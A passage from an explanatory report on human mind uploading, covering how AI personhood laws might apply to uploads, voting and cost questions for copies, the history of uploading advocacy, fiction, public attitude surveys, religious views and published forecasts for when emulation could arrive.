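| The novel | the contract probably ends | she has to finish it | two authors owe one book |
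| Citizenship | ended | continues | two people need one identity number |
| Sentence | ended | two years left | both remember the fraud |

Courts have dealt with living people who were legally dead. In 2013, Donald Miller Jr. asked an Ohio judge to undo a 1994 ruling that he had died. Miller appeared in court, but the judge refused because Ohio law allowed only three years to reverse such a ruling. A similar limit would expire while Ruth's brain was still in storage.

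Benjamin Schreiber, an Iowa prisoner whose heart had stopped before doctors revived him, argued that he had died and so had completed his life sentence. In 2019 an appeals court said that he was either alive and had to stay in prison, or dead and couldn't appeal. Ruth wants to count as alive so she can claim the house, but as dead so she doesn't have to serve her prison sentence, and a court would probably make her choose. If she chose to be alive, the judge would also have to decide whether to measure her sentence in subjective or calendar time. If she ran at 1,000 times natural speed, she could serve two subjective years in under 18 hours, while two calendar years would feel like 2,000 years.

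A second copy complicates legal standing, more in some cases than in others. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest that closely related copies might share rights and responsibilities, much as we hold people responsible for what they did years ago. That seems fair for a tax fraud that both copies remember committing, but much less fair for a fraud that one of them commits ten years after they separate.

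If the scan had left Ruth alive, she and the upload would have had to share her life from the start. IEET's *The Right to be Uploaded* considers making the upload a legal dependant who receives the original's rights when the original dies, but objects that this would give the upload a motive for murder. Pausing the upload until the original dies would avoid the problem, but the upload would miss the years in between, as discussed earlier.

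The upload's contracts could be her biggest practical problem. Marinotti and Lubin (2021), in *Law, Artificial Intelligence, And Science Fiction*, use the television comedy *Upload* to explore what happens to people who accept a host's standard terms on their deathbeds. California courts can refuse to enforce terms that are too harsh, but a court that didn't regard the upload as a person might not consider whether they are too harsh on her. She might not own her work either, because the US Copyright Office registers only works by human authors. If she finishes a novel, she may have no copyright to sell.

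### Whether AI personhood laws would catch her

The upload could ask to be recognized as a new legal person, as companies are, instead of claiming to be the old Ruth. *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (Alexander and Caviola, 2026) reports that legislators in 12 states have introduced bills since 2022 that could prevent this, and that four states have enacted them. The bills' sponsors don't seem to have been thinking about uploads. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) reports that the Idaho legislator behind the first law warned of orangutans with rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots.

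Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2022) denies personhood to artificial intelligence and inanimate objects, among other things, but doesn't define either term. Ruth's lawyer could argue that her intelligence isn't artificial because nobody designed it. The state could reply that a computer is an inanimate object. She might answer, roughly as functionalists would, that she is the activity running on the computer and not the computer itself. A judge could reasonably rule for either side.

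Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) also leaves artificial intelligence undefined, but is stricter. It bars courts and the legislature from recognising legal personhood in anything on its list, and defines a human being as a member of the species *Homo sapiens*. An upload has no cells or DNA, so she would struggle to qualify as human. The legislature could repeal the law. In its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025), the Nonhuman Rights Project asks a court to strike it down as vague and unconstitutional. The case was pending in June 2026.

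Liebman points out that North Dakota legislators removed a prohibition from their bill before passing it, though Alexander and Caviola count the law as a ban. As passed, North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* contains a general definition of "person" that excludes artificial intelligence and inanimate objects. A later statute could presumably use a wider definition for uploads.

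Tennessee's law of April 2026 gives an uploaded person the weakest case for legal personhood. FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025) summarises it as excluding any software program, computer hardware or type of machine from the meaning of "person". An uploaded person certainly runs as software on hardware, so it doesn't matter under this law whether their intelligence is artificial.

A bill in the Ohio General Assembly, *H. B. No. 469*, would go further. It defines AI as "any software, machine, or system capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions" by computational methods, which describes an upload very well. The bill would declare her nonsentient for all legal purposes and stop her from marrying, owning property or managing a company. Anything she earned would belong to whoever developed, deployed or ran her. Her owner would also have to keep her under proper control, and might be negligent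 for letting her do as she liked. The bill was still in a House committee in August 2026.

Gradual replacement would avoid some of this. A patient who kept a living body would count as alive under the death act's circulation test throughout, and would still look like *Homo sapiens* to a Utah court. But the act's other test, read literally, would count her as dead once surgeons had removed her last neuron, even if she could still move and talk.

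These laws may not last as long as a stored brain, but none of them expires automatically. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) recommends adding a ten-year limit or a compulsory review if the science changes. Either would help uploads, since legislators would at least have to reconsider the laws once uploads existed.

### Her own voice

Laws on digital replicas of the dead could also restrict Ruth. In California, anyone who puts a computer-generated replica of a dead celebrity's voice or likeness in a film or recording without the heirs' permission can owe them at least $10,000. This protection lasts 70 years after death. If Ruth was famous enough, her upload might need Paul's permission to record her own audiobook. She would argue that the law covers only recordings in which the real person didn't perform, and the court would again have to decide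 whether she is Ruth.

An Ohio law in force since March 2026 similarly bans using AI to copy a person's voice or likeness without permission to sell a product, according to *Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump's Opposition to State-Level Laws* (2026). Tennessee's law also applies to people who distribute software whose primary purpose is to produce an identifiable individual's voice or likeness, according to Morrison Foerster's summary. This would fit many chatbots of the dead, but the host of an upload could argue that its software's primary purpose is to keep someone alive.

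None of these laws protects memories or thoughts, so a thief who ran a copy of Ruth without giving it a voice or face would not break them.

### Ways to give an upload legal standing

| Remedy | What Ruth gains | What happens to a second copy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust or company | money and contracts held in its name | both depend on the same trustees | the trustees could betray her |
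| One legal person per lineage | her old property, marriage and vote | shares them with the first | each copy answers for the other |
| New registration | rights in her own name | registers separately | she loses her old ties |

Only the first is available now. Some cryonicists have already set up trusts to hold money for their revived selves. Ruth could do the same, with instructions to pay for her hosting and sue anyone who mistreats her. Alexander and Caviola note that existing laws don't settle whether a non-person can run a corporation. She might therefore be able to manage a company that owned her hardware, although the Ohio bill would forbid that. For smaller deals, *Legal Personhood* suggests that a private arbitrator could hold the money in escrow until both sides had done what they promised. But a company can't marry or vote on her behalf, and if it owns her scan, whoever gains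 control of the company controls her.

Under the second remedy, all of Ruth's copies would count as one person in law. Making a copy would bring no extra votes or benefits, and she couldn't escape a debt by uploading. This would work well for copies that last an afternoon, but over forty years it would become intolerable, because a copy who had built a separate life could lose her home to pay another copy's gambling debts. A stolen copy would also have a claim on the family savings.

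Registration would treat the upload as a new adult. She would start with whatever Ruth had left her, and Paul would not be married to her unless they married again. Each copy would register separately. Registration is the simplest of the three approaches to administer, and it gives every copy an authority to hear her complaints. A legislature could reasonably combine it with the lineage rule, so that each copy had her own property and right to sue but the lineage shared one vote.

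### Votes for copies

In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. Ruth could have reversed that result with the votes of 538 copies of herself, but at 37,500 chips each, the copies would have needed about half of all the AI chips that exist today.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, ask what we would do if humans could reproduce as easily as digital minds. If anyone could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would soon limit births or require parents to post a bond covering the child's needs. If people could duplicate themselves, constitutions would change to stop whoever could afford the most "voting-clones" from winning elections. One option is to make the creator share a single vote with the copies. Shulman and Bostrom think such rules may be acceptable for digital minds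 because we would accept them for humans.

In their 2023 paper, they say more bluntly that society must either modify the principle of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds that will reliably support a cause. They also hold that a mind's moral status shouldn't depend on what it is made of or how it came to exist. But they would allow limits on the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, so that nobody gains by making them.

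Making copies share one vote removes the incentive to copy people for votes, but it is hard on a copy who has lived independently for decades and has only a thousandth of a vote. She could receive a full vote after 18 years, as children do. The law would have to count calendar years, because an emulation running at 1,000 times natural speed would experience 18 years in less than a week. A political party could still make copies 18 years before an election, though it would have to pay to keep them running.

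No voting rule works well for both sides once copies greatly outnumber biological people. If every copy has a full vote, the copies could take control of taxes and property, but if copies share votes, a biological minority would govern everyone else indefinitely. Shulman and Bostrom point out that humans could do extremely well with even 0.01 percent of the resources in an economy that digital minds had made vastly richer, though they admit that the hard part is making such a bargain last. Caviola and Saad's respondents expected public support for full civil rights to stay limited in the first decade, although that question assumed the first digital minds would come from machine learning.

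### Who could afford it

The first human scan would be the most expensive because someone has to pay for the research and build the plant. Even at one cent per neuron, it would cost $860 million. Later customers would pay mostly for machine time and proofreading, but their price might fall slowly. By the figures given earlier, the cost per neuron has halved roughly every five years since 1986. At that rate, the price of a scan would take another 70 years to fall from $860 million to $86,000.

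People would also have to queue to be scanned. By the earlier estimate, a thousand fast microscopes would need 16 years to scan one brain, so scanning a thousand people a year would take 16 million microscopes.

Running Ruth's upload could cost more than scanning her. At $75,000 an hour, one year at natural speed costs $657 million. If the price of computing halves every two years, running her continuously from now on would cost about $1.9 billion in total, nearly all of it in the first decade. Pausing her for ten years first would reduce the total to $59 million, so a rich early customer would be paying mainly to avoid the wait.

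Someone who can't afford a scan could be preserved and wait for one. The Cryonics Institute, a US non-profit, charges about $28,000 for ordinary cryonics. If preservation with fixative cost about the same, many people with life insurance could afford it.

### Whether the first uploads could stay ahead

A rich person's fortune normally shrinks at death, when governments tax it and heirs divide it. Suppose someone with $1 billion uploads, and the money grows by 5 percent a year after inflation with none of it spent. After a century, the upload would have $131 billion. If the person had died instead, and the money had passed through three generations with a 40 percent tax and two heirs each time, each great-grandchild would have about $3.6 billion. The upload would be 37 times as rich as each of them, and could also keep its job, board seats and contacts.

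Running faster and making copies would widen the gap. Shulman and Bostrom note that a digital mind can rent more hardware to gain extra subjective years, turning wealth into time far more efficiently than a human can. An uploaded investor who ran three times as fast as rivals would have more time to study each decision, and copies of that investor could watch several markets at once.

There are good reasons to doubt that this would happen with the first uploads:

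- They might run as slowly as the Fudan network, in which case their rivals would have made every decision before they had read the question.
- They would have the worst scans. Later customers would get better ones for less money, and an early customer couldn't go back for another because the first scan destroyed the brain.
- Copying would cut their wages, by Hanson's argument, and new AI might already do the same work for less.
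- Governments could replace inheritance tax. An annual wealth tax of about 1.7 percent takes as much over 30 years as a single 40 percent tax at death.

Current law would also slow the rich down, because an upload's fortune would go to the heirs. But the rich can afford trusts that avoid this, so a ban on personhood might hurt Ruth more than a billionaire. Even wealth kept from the heirs could be lost to war or expropriation. Bostrom and Shulman warn that if these kept happening at their usual intervals, but on digital timescales, a normal human lifespan would include an implausible number of them. The first owners of an economy of fast uploads could therefore lose their wealth as easily as they gained it.

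The danger of entrenchment seems greatest if scanning stays expensive long after computing becomes cheap. A few dozen people could then run as fast emulations and copy themselves while everyone else waited to be scanned.

### Making access fairer

A government could allocate scanning slots as hospitals allocate scarce organs for transplant, giving priority to the dying and drawing lots among them. The lottery would stop rich people from buying earlier slots, but not from building their own scanning facilities. A tax on emulations that run faster than a biological brain could fund other people's scans and reduce the advantage of uploading early.

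Preserving everyone would cost less than scanning them. About 3 million Americans die each year, so preserving them all at $28,000 each would cost $84 billion a year, less than 2 percent of US health care spending. But most of them die at times and in places where nobody could start the procedure within 14 minutes.

Loans would let people upload now and pay later, but an upload who owed her host $60 million would have little power to refuse work. A guaranteed income would protect her better. Shulman and Bostrom point out that copying could quickly exhaust such a scheme, because each new copy would be entitled to the same payment, so copying would have to be limited. In the longer run, Bostrom and Shulman suggest that everyone should get at least "a fantastically good life", with the option of becoming something other than a biological human.

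Marinotti and Lubin question whether equal access should come first. In the TV series *Upload*, activists campaign for everyone's right to enter the digital afterlife while the people already inside can't own anything or leave. If uploads had no more rights than the Ohio bill would give them, subsidised uploading would mostly supply hosts with more captive workers.

Assisted-dying laws create a different inequality. People with Alzheimer's disease usually lose the capacity to consent long before doctors expect them to die within six months. So the people whose brains are deteriorating fastest can't use the one legal route to prompt preservation, even if they can afford it.

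## Who has wanted uploading, and how fiction, the public and religions see it

Most people who have wanted uploading hoped to avoid death, and some also hoped to keep up with machines smarter than they were. People had both motives before anyone seriously tried to map a brain.

### The first proposals

In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), the physicist J. D. Bernal imagined people who outlive their bodies as brains in cylinders, wired to instruments and eventually to each other. The brain stays alive, so this isn't uploading. Arthur C. Clarke, who greatly admired the book, described something closer to uploading in his novel *The City and the Stars* (1956), where a computer stores the citizens of a city as patterns and later builds them new bodies.

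George Martin, an American researcher on ageing, turned the idea into a proposal in 1971. *First mind uploading proposal, 1971* (Prisco, 2010) quotes the main passage, in which Martin assumes that scientists will one day read out the information in "cryobiologically preserved brains" and transfer it to computers much faster than neurons. Commenters pointed out that Clarke had the idea first, though he never tried to explain the details. Most researchers still have Martin's order of steps (preserve, read, run) in mind.

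Martin wanted immortality. In 1986, Moravec thought his proposals were realistic and desirable because he considered it an "annoying certainty" that superintelligent machines would otherwise leave people behind. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, wanted artificial brain parts so that people could live longer and think better. In his 1994 essay *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, he used Landauer's estimate of human memory to argue that a lifetime's learning might fit on a compact disc. The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought uploading to a much larger audience with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He thought a copy made from a scan would be someone else, and preferred gradual replacement.

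### From a magazine to a research programme

In the 1990s, interest in uploading centered on the Extropians, a group of technological optimists with a magazine, *Extropy*, and a busy mailing list. According to the references in Filiss's *Uploading*, between 1993 and 1994 the magazine published work by Moravec, an article on uploading consciousness by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, and the Hanson essay about the contract lawyer. Enthusiasts also wrote fiction. *Uploading* (1998), posted to the newsgroup alt.extropians, is the diary of an early mind-transfer patient who attends briefings with his brain surgeons in 2031.

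This interest fed directly into the research. Carboncopies lists Hanson, Merkle, Ken Hayworth and Randal Koene among the contributors to the 2008 roadmap. Koene, a Dutch neuroscientist, did much to spread the term "whole brain emulation" and co-founded Carboncopies. The organization is now updating the roadmap through workshops and drafts open to public comment.

In *Killed by bad philosophy*, Hayworth (2010) called preservation followed by uploading "a cure for death". The prizes from his Brain Preservation Foundation tested only preservation. The foundation awarded the smaller prize for a rabbit brain in 2016 and $80,000 for a pig brain in March 2018.

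Dmitry Itskov, a Russian media entrepreneur, was more impatient. His 2045 Initiative, launched in 2011, planned a thought-controlled robot body by 2020, a human brain living inside a robot by 2025, an artificial brain holding someone's personality by 2035 and a hologram body by 2045. The first goal was reasonable, since paralysed people have controlled robotic arms through implants. The second deadline has passed without anyone coming close. Eon Systems, the company behind the disputed fly, is trying to build emulations in stages, starting with small animals.

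### Nectome's deposits

In 2018, Nectome invited people to pay a refundable $10,000 deposit to join a waiting list. MIT Technology Review's *A startup is pitching a mind-uploading service that is “100 percent fatal”* reported that 25 people had paid. One was Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, who told the magazine, "I assume my brain will be uploaded to the cloud." Nectome planned to connect dying customers to its pumps while they were still alive, under general anaesthesia, and believed that California's assisted-dying law would allow this.

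Hayworth, whose foundation had just awarded the pig prize, said he would probably choose the method himself if he were dying. But he thought asking for deposits before doctors and ethicists had discussed a published protocol might look like enticing people to kill themselves. Michael Hendricks, a neuroscientist at McGill University, objected to the whole idea and called it "comically arrogant" to burden future generations with brain banks.

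MIT was a subcontractor on Nectome's federal grant of $960,000, about a third of which went to the laboratory of Edward Boyden, a co-inventor of expansion microscopy. Within weeks of the article, MIT ended the arrangement after reviewing the science behind the company's commercial plans and some of its public statements (Korosec, 2018, *MIT Ends Contract With Nectome, the 100% Fatal Brain Freeze Startup*). MIT said nobody knew whether any method could preserve every kind of molecule involved in memory, or whether anyone could recreate a person's consciousness. It was criticizing the company's sales pitch more than the chemistry, which it still described as potentially useful for mapping circuits and studying brain disorders.

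The roboticist Rodney Brooks questioned whether anyone in the future would bother to revive Nectome's customers, however well they were preserved. He compared them to Ötzi, the man whose 5,000-year-old body emerged from an Alpine glacier in 1991. Doctors would have revived Ötzi if they could, and Italy would gladly have supported him for life, but ten thousand Ötzis would have been much less welcome. Brooks expected future societies to revive celebrities, and families to revive parents and spouses, but doubted that strangers would pay for everyone else. A trust fund might partly solve this, if it survived long enough. He also suggested storing a few rabbits, preserved in the same way, with each customer so that technicians could practise on them first.

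*Afterlife* (Costandi, 2026) noted in October that Nectome had still not delivered the service Altman put money towards. Others have gone ahead with preservation on a small scale. *The Brits Paying To Be Frozen After Death* (Rowlands, 2026) introduces a report by the journalist Chantalle Edmunds, who joined a dozen people at a hotel in Sheffield to practise preparing a body for cryopreservation. One of them, who 40 years ago became the first person in Britain to sign up for cryonics, now plans to preserve only his brain. A woman in the report describes her mother's preservation as a "triumph". Sparks Brain Preservation, a non-profit in Oregon, had fixed the mother's brain with aldehyde, and the rest of her body was cremated.

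### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Two much larger projects are often mistaken for attempts at uploading. According to *Uploading Yourself to the Cloud*, podcast notes by Hughes and Eisikovits, the neuroscientist Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005, and it finished in 2024. Its best-known result, from 2015, was a model of about 31,000 neurons in a tiny piece of rat cortex. The team measured samples of cells from many rats, then used software to place neurons and synapses according to statistical rules. The wiring wasn't copied from any one rat, so even a perfect version of the model would not have had any rat's memories.

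Markram also led the Human Brain Project in its early years. The project ran from 2013 to 2023 and cost the European Union and its partners about €600 million. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter complaining about its narrow aims and poor management. New leaders moved it towards brain atlases, shared computing tools and medical research, and it left behind a research platform called EBRAINS. The project aimed to understand brains in general, so it didn't need to preserve any particular person.

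The confusion also appears in academic papers. Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021) say in *The dark path to eternal life*, a study of attitudes to uploading, that Blue Brain had "digitized the whole cortex of a mouse". Blue Brain had actually published a statistical guess at how a typical mouse's cortex is wired.

### What fiction added

| Work | What happens | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| *Neuromancer* (William Gibson, 1984) | a dead hacker runs as a read-only recording and asks to be erased | a mind that can't learn |
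| "Learning to Be Me" (Greg Egan, 1990) | a computer in the head learns to imitate the brain, then replaces it | a copy that drifts without anyone noticing |
| *Permutation City* (Egan, 1994) | uploads run slower than real time and pay for their own computing | wealth as speed |
| *Surface Detail* (Iain M. Banks, 2010) | societies keep virtual hells for the dead, and others go to war over them | torture as public policy |
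| "San Junipero" (*Black Mirror*, 2016) | two old women fall in love in a simulated seaside town | uploading as a happy ending that someone might still refuse |
| *Upload* (2020–2025) | a company sells places in a digital afterlife | death as a subscription |
| "Lena" (qntm, 2021) | the first good brain scan becomes a standard file that anyone can run | a person as lab equipment |
| *Pantheon* (2022–2023) | companies secretly scan people and put them to work | uploads as stolen labour and weapons |

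Gibson's hacker closely resembles a frozen emulation, though Gibson wrote him more than 20 years before the roadmap. He can talk and solve problems, but he forgets everything when someone disconnects him. Egan's 1990 story shows a gap in Moravec's procedure. A "teacher" keeps the device in step with the brain, as Moravec's surgeon does, but the narrator's teacher fails. One of the two minds then controls the body while the other can only watch, and nobody else can tell that anything is wrong.

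"Lena" is written as an encyclopedia article about the scan of a man named Miguel Acevedo. Its horror comes from the dry tone in which it explains how to get useful work out of him, including what to tell him when he wakes. Bhargava reads the television series *Upload* as a satire on selling the afterlife, in which customers who can't afford the premium service become "2Gigs", with little data and no customer service.

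### Whether the stories influenced anyone

There is good evidence that fiction directly influenced advocates in a few cases. Robert Ettinger, the cryonics pioneer, credited Neil R. Jones's "The Jameson Satellite", a 1931 magazine story he read as a boy, as an influence. *Souls in Silicon* (Pohl and Moravec, 1993) retells the story, in which a professor's frozen corpse orbits for 40 million years until aliens thaw his brain and put it in a robot. Frederik Pohl was a science fiction novelist who, in this article, also advocated uploading. The article points out that nearly all such stories kept the physical brain, which seemed a poor route to immortality because brains decay.

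Minsky wrote an afterword to Vernor Vinge's *True Names*, a story in which an elderly woman is gradually moving herself into a computer network. Terasem, the movement that Martine Rothblatt co-founded, takes its name from Earthseed, the fictional religion in Octavia Butler's novel *Parable of the Sower*.

Fiction's influence on public views of uploading is mostly assumed. "San Junipero" won two Emmys, but the awards aren't evidence that it made viewers keener on uploading. The studies described next found that people who like science fiction approve of uploading more, but the same curiosity could lead someone to like science fiction and to approve of uploading.

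### Who approves, and by how much

The most direct research comes from Michael Laakasuo's group in Helsinki. Participants read a story based on Moravec's procedure, in which a scientist lets tiny machines replace his neurons one by one and copy them to a computer. His body collapses and he wakes up in the computer. Participants then rate on seven-point scales whether he acted rightly.

Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues (2018), in *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, tested reactions to mind uploading in 952 people: 268 Americans online, 381 visitors to a Finnish library and 303 Finnish students. Among the students, each extra point of interest in science fiction, on a seven-point scale, went with 0.21 points more approval. The keenest fan would therefore score about 1.3 points higher than someone with no interest, other things being equal, which is a fair-sized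 gap. Approval was 0.17 points lower for each point of sexual disgust (how much someone minds overhearing strangers having sex, for example) and 0.14 lower for each point of concern for moral purity. Together, the three traits explained only about 9 percent of the variation in the students' approval.

The library experiment found no detectable difference between versions in which the scientist moved into a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain, but with about 40 readers per version, it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Religious Americans disapproved more even after the team controlled for concern about purity and familiarity with science fiction, but religious Finns did not.

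One of the paper's conclusions looks wrong. It says that people who condemn suicide approved of uploading more, and concludes that people don't see uploading as a kind of suicide. But all four statements on the suicide scale defend suicide, and the paper says that higher scores mean greater approval of suicide. Unless the team reversed the scores without saying so, the result means that people who accept suicide approved of uploading more. The study also found a link between fear of death and approval of uploading, but it was weak and no longer significant in the final analysis. The group's later papers repeat both claims.

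The 2021 study surveyed 1,007 English-speaking adults about the same scientist. Approval had a correlation of −0.32 with sexual disgust, 0.26 with utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas, and 0.18 with Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others for one's own benefit. The team had predicted a link with psychopathy, but it was not robust, so they tried Machiavellianism instead and got a better fit. The study's headline finding, the link with Machiavellianism, is therefore exploratory.

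Laakasuo and colleagues take this as support for the worry that callous people would be the first to upload themselves and would then abuse their power, but a correlation of 0.18 is too small to support much worry. Of two participants picked at random, the more Machiavellian one would also be the more approving about 56 percent of the time. Approving of a scientist in a story also isn't the same as wanting to do the same. Another study asked more directly how willing people would be to use several enhancements themselves, including uploading. PsyPost's *Dark personality traits linked to a greater desire to enhance oneself* (2022) reports that Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy were associated with greater willingness. Even so, money and terminal illness would probably affect who uploaded first far more than personality would.

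### What larger polls say

No representative poll from 2025 or 2026 seems to have covered uploading itself. The closest may be YouGov (2025), which asked 7,352 British adults about a science-fiction world that few advocates of uploading would want, in which humanity has merged into one mind and nobody has free will.

Older polls on immortality suggest that most people don't want to live forever. In a 2021 survey of 5,153 British adults, 19 percent said they would like to live forever if scientists could arrange it, and 60 percent would not (Waite and Spencer 2022, *The promise of scientific immortality*). Men were about twice as likely as women to want it (25 percent against 12). Thirteen percent of all respondents wanted to be frozen after death and revived centuries later, compared with 22 percent of those under 30. Younger people may stay keener as they age, or they may change their minds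 as death gets closer.

The rich may be more enthusiastic. Futurism's *Why are we not surprised?* reports that 41 percent of America's wealthiest would download their consciousness into a computer to live forever. A consultancy and a venture capital firm produced that figure, so it deserves less weight than one from an academic survey.

The public is cool towards preservation, but many doctors are open to it. *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* reports that 49.1 percent of 334 US physicians were comfortable with patients choosing it and 30 percent were uncomfortable. About 71 percent would support giving dying patients blood thinners to improve the result. For patients who also chose an assisted death, 44.3 percent supported starting the procedure before the heart stopped, which is roughly what caused the outcry in 2018.

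The public may be less welcoming to a conscious upload than to a preserved brain. Anthis and Ladak (2024) found in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* that 69 percent of US adults in 2023 supported banning sentient AI, although 38 percent supported legal rights for it if it existed. Respondents might feel differently about an upload of someone they knew. The experts surveyed by Caviola and Saad predicted that, ten years after the first digital mind, 60 percent of citizens would believe digital minds existed (the median forecast), but they were picturing AI built by machine learning.

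### Does heaven compete with uploading?

If religion mainly relieves the fear of death, believers should have less use for uploading, and there is some evidence of this. Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023), in *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, went back to the 1,007 people from the 2021 study. Approval of the scientist averaged 3.91 out of 7 among those who believed in an afterlife, 4.21 among those who were unsure, and 4.58 among those who expected nothing after death. People who felt that their lives mattered in the grand scheme of things also approved less. But even the believers were close to neutral, and everyone answered the afterlife question after reading the story, which might have affected their answers.

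The British survey shows a less consistent pattern. Among people who attend services at least fortnightly, 71 percent rejected living forever through science, compared with 60 percent of those who never attend. But support for being frozen was 13 percent both among those who definitely believed in an afterlife and among those who definitely didn't. Waite and Spencer, writing for a Christian think tank, suggest that religions usually promise transformation as well as endless life because people as they are couldn't bear eternity.

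### Bodies, souls and patterns

Catholic teaching is hard to reconcile with the idea of a person made of software. The Catechism says that body and soul form a single nature, that God creates each soul directly, and that the soul will rejoin the body at the resurrection. The Vatican's 2025 document on AI, *Antiqua et nova*, ties human intelligence to life in a body. On this account, a scan couldn't capture the soul, and Catholics wouldn't need uploading to live again after death.

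Protestant theologians disagree about what a soul is. In an essay that Hughes and Eisikovits recommend, Ted Peters, a Lutheran, compares several Christian accounts of the soul and asks which are compatible with uploading. He regards resurrection as a gift from God that engineers can't supply, and thinks transhumanists (people who want technology to overcome human limits) are too confident that progress will make us good. John Polkinghorne, a physicist who became an Anglican priest, came close to the view of uploading's supporters. He described the soul as an information-bearing pattern that God remembers after death and gives a new body. Anyone who accepts this already believes that a person can survive as a pattern between bodies, and can object to uploading only because humans, rather than God, do the copying.

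The Talmud tells of a blind man who carried a lame man into an orchard to steal figs. Each claimed that he couldn't have done it alone, so the owner put one on top of the other and judged them together, as God will judge body and soul. The story counts against the idea that a mind without its body is the whole person. In the early 18th century, Rabbi Tzvi Ashkenazi ruled that a golem, an artificial man, couldn't be one of the ten men needed for communal prayer. An upload might ask for an exception to this ruling, since the person it came from was born in the usual way.

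According to the Quran, the spirit is God's affair and humans know little about it. But the 11th-century theologian al-Ghazali argued that God could resurrect someone in a body made of entirely different matter, because the soul makes a person who they are. His argument answers the objection that an upload is made of the wrong material, but it makes the objection that an upload would lack the person's soul harder to answer, because a technician moving data has no way to move the soul with it.

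Buddhists have less reason to worry about whether an upload is really you, since they deny that there is a permanent self to lose. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit discussed the resemblance between this view and his own. In a conversation with scientists published in 1992, the Dalai Lama said he couldn't rule out a stream of consciousness entering a computer if the physical conditions and the karma were right. Buddhists also count craving for continued existence among the causes of suffering, so a Buddhist could think uploading possible and still advise against wanting it.

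### Religions that welcome it

The Mormon Transhumanist Association, founded in 2006 and independent of the main Mormon church, holds that God intends people to use technology to bring about immortality and resurrection. This view fits with Mormon scripture, in which all spirit is a kind of matter, and so something engineers can work on. But in the same scripture God has a body of flesh and bones, so life in a data centre fits awkwardly with a Mormon idea of heaven. A Mormon might find Hébert's plan to renew the living brain easier to accept than uploading.

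Terasem, the religion most committed to uploading, has four core beliefs: life is purposeful, death is optional, God is technological and love is essential. Members make mindfiles so that future software can bring them back. This method reconstructs a person from traces, and it captures less of the person than any other route to uploading.

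## When uploading could arrive, and whether AI would deliver it

Published forecasts for the first human emulation range from the late 2040s to the 2120s. Much of the spread is because the forecasters were predicting different things. Most of them seem to have assumed that humans would do the research.

### What the forecasters were asked

The earliest date comes from Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*. With generous funding and no major setbacks, he expects a mouse emulation in the mid-2030s and a human one in the late 2040s. His cautious estimate puts human emulation 20 to 50 years later, between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. He led the team behind the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues, but these dates are his own estimates.

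Schons's demanding definition requires verified wiring, connections that grow and disappear, interacting neuromodulators and a virtual body. But his $100 million budget for an insect-sized emulation has question marks in place of costs for the extra experiments on growing connections and neuromodulators, so he hasn't fully costed the hardest parts. His dates also depend on software that can predict how neurons behave from images of dead tissue, an approach he says might fail entirely. He thinks that, on current trends, recording a whole mouse brain is 20 to 50 years away and recording a human one could take centuries.

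In a 2024 survey, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked neuroscientists when an emulation would exist that responds indistinguishably from the brain it copies. The median date for even odds was 2045 for a worm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. For a human, the median date was 2075 at 10 percent confidence and 2200 at 90 percent. These dates are rough, partly because respondents could not choose a year between 2095 and 2125.

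They also fit badly with another answer in the same survey. The median respondent gave only a 62 percent chance that an emulation could reproduce an animal's long-term memory behaviour, even if it were built from a complete map of the animal's brain and recordings from it. Someone who believed that could hardly be 90 percent sure of a human emulation by any date. Perhaps many respondents answered the question about dates as if emulation were certain to be possible.

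Schons and the neuroscientists disagree most about small animals. He thinks accurately emulating a fruit fly or larval zebrafish, which has over 100,000 neurons, could take three to eight years if someone paid for it. The neuroscientists give a 50% chance that a worm with 300 neurons will be emulated within just under two decades.

McKenzie and colleagues asked 22 preservation practitioners how likely each method was to ever be technically able to revive people preserved by 2025, assuming the storage organisations survived. They didn't ask when emulation would arrive. The average answer was 62 percent for emulation, 53 percent for molecular nanotechnology (machines that can move individual atoms and molecules) and 23 percent for more conventional cell repair. Fourteen respondents expected emulation to come first. The team acknowledges that people who preserve brains are probably more hopeful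 than other scientists.

### Where 2064 comes from

Writers often credit the 2008 roadmap with a 50 percent date of 2064. The date actually comes from the Monte Carlo model that Sandberg published in 2014. A Monte Carlo model repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. In each of 100,000 runs, Sandberg drew a level of detail, a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, a future path for computing costs, and dates when scanning and neuroscience would be ready. Emulation arrived when the last requirement was met:

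*T* = max(*T*(hardware), *T*(scanning), *T*(neuroscience))

Half of the successful runs finished before 2064, a quarter before 2053 and three-quarters before 2080. These figures exclude the 20 percent of runs in which computers never became good enough. Including those runs would move the median date to the early 2070s.

An earlier version of the model gave 2059 as the date for emulation. In *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson objected that it assumed computing costs would soon reach a floor. When Sandberg removed the floor, the date moved about 50 years later, to 2115, because the simpler curve missed the faster progress in computing after 2000.

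Hardware was the last requirement to arrive in 56 percent of the model's runs, but that result now looks out of date. The 37,500 H100s that could hold one emulation would cost about $940 million at roughly $25,000 each, just within the model's largest budget. Scanning and neuroscience look like the bigger obstacles today.

### Why most writers expect AI first

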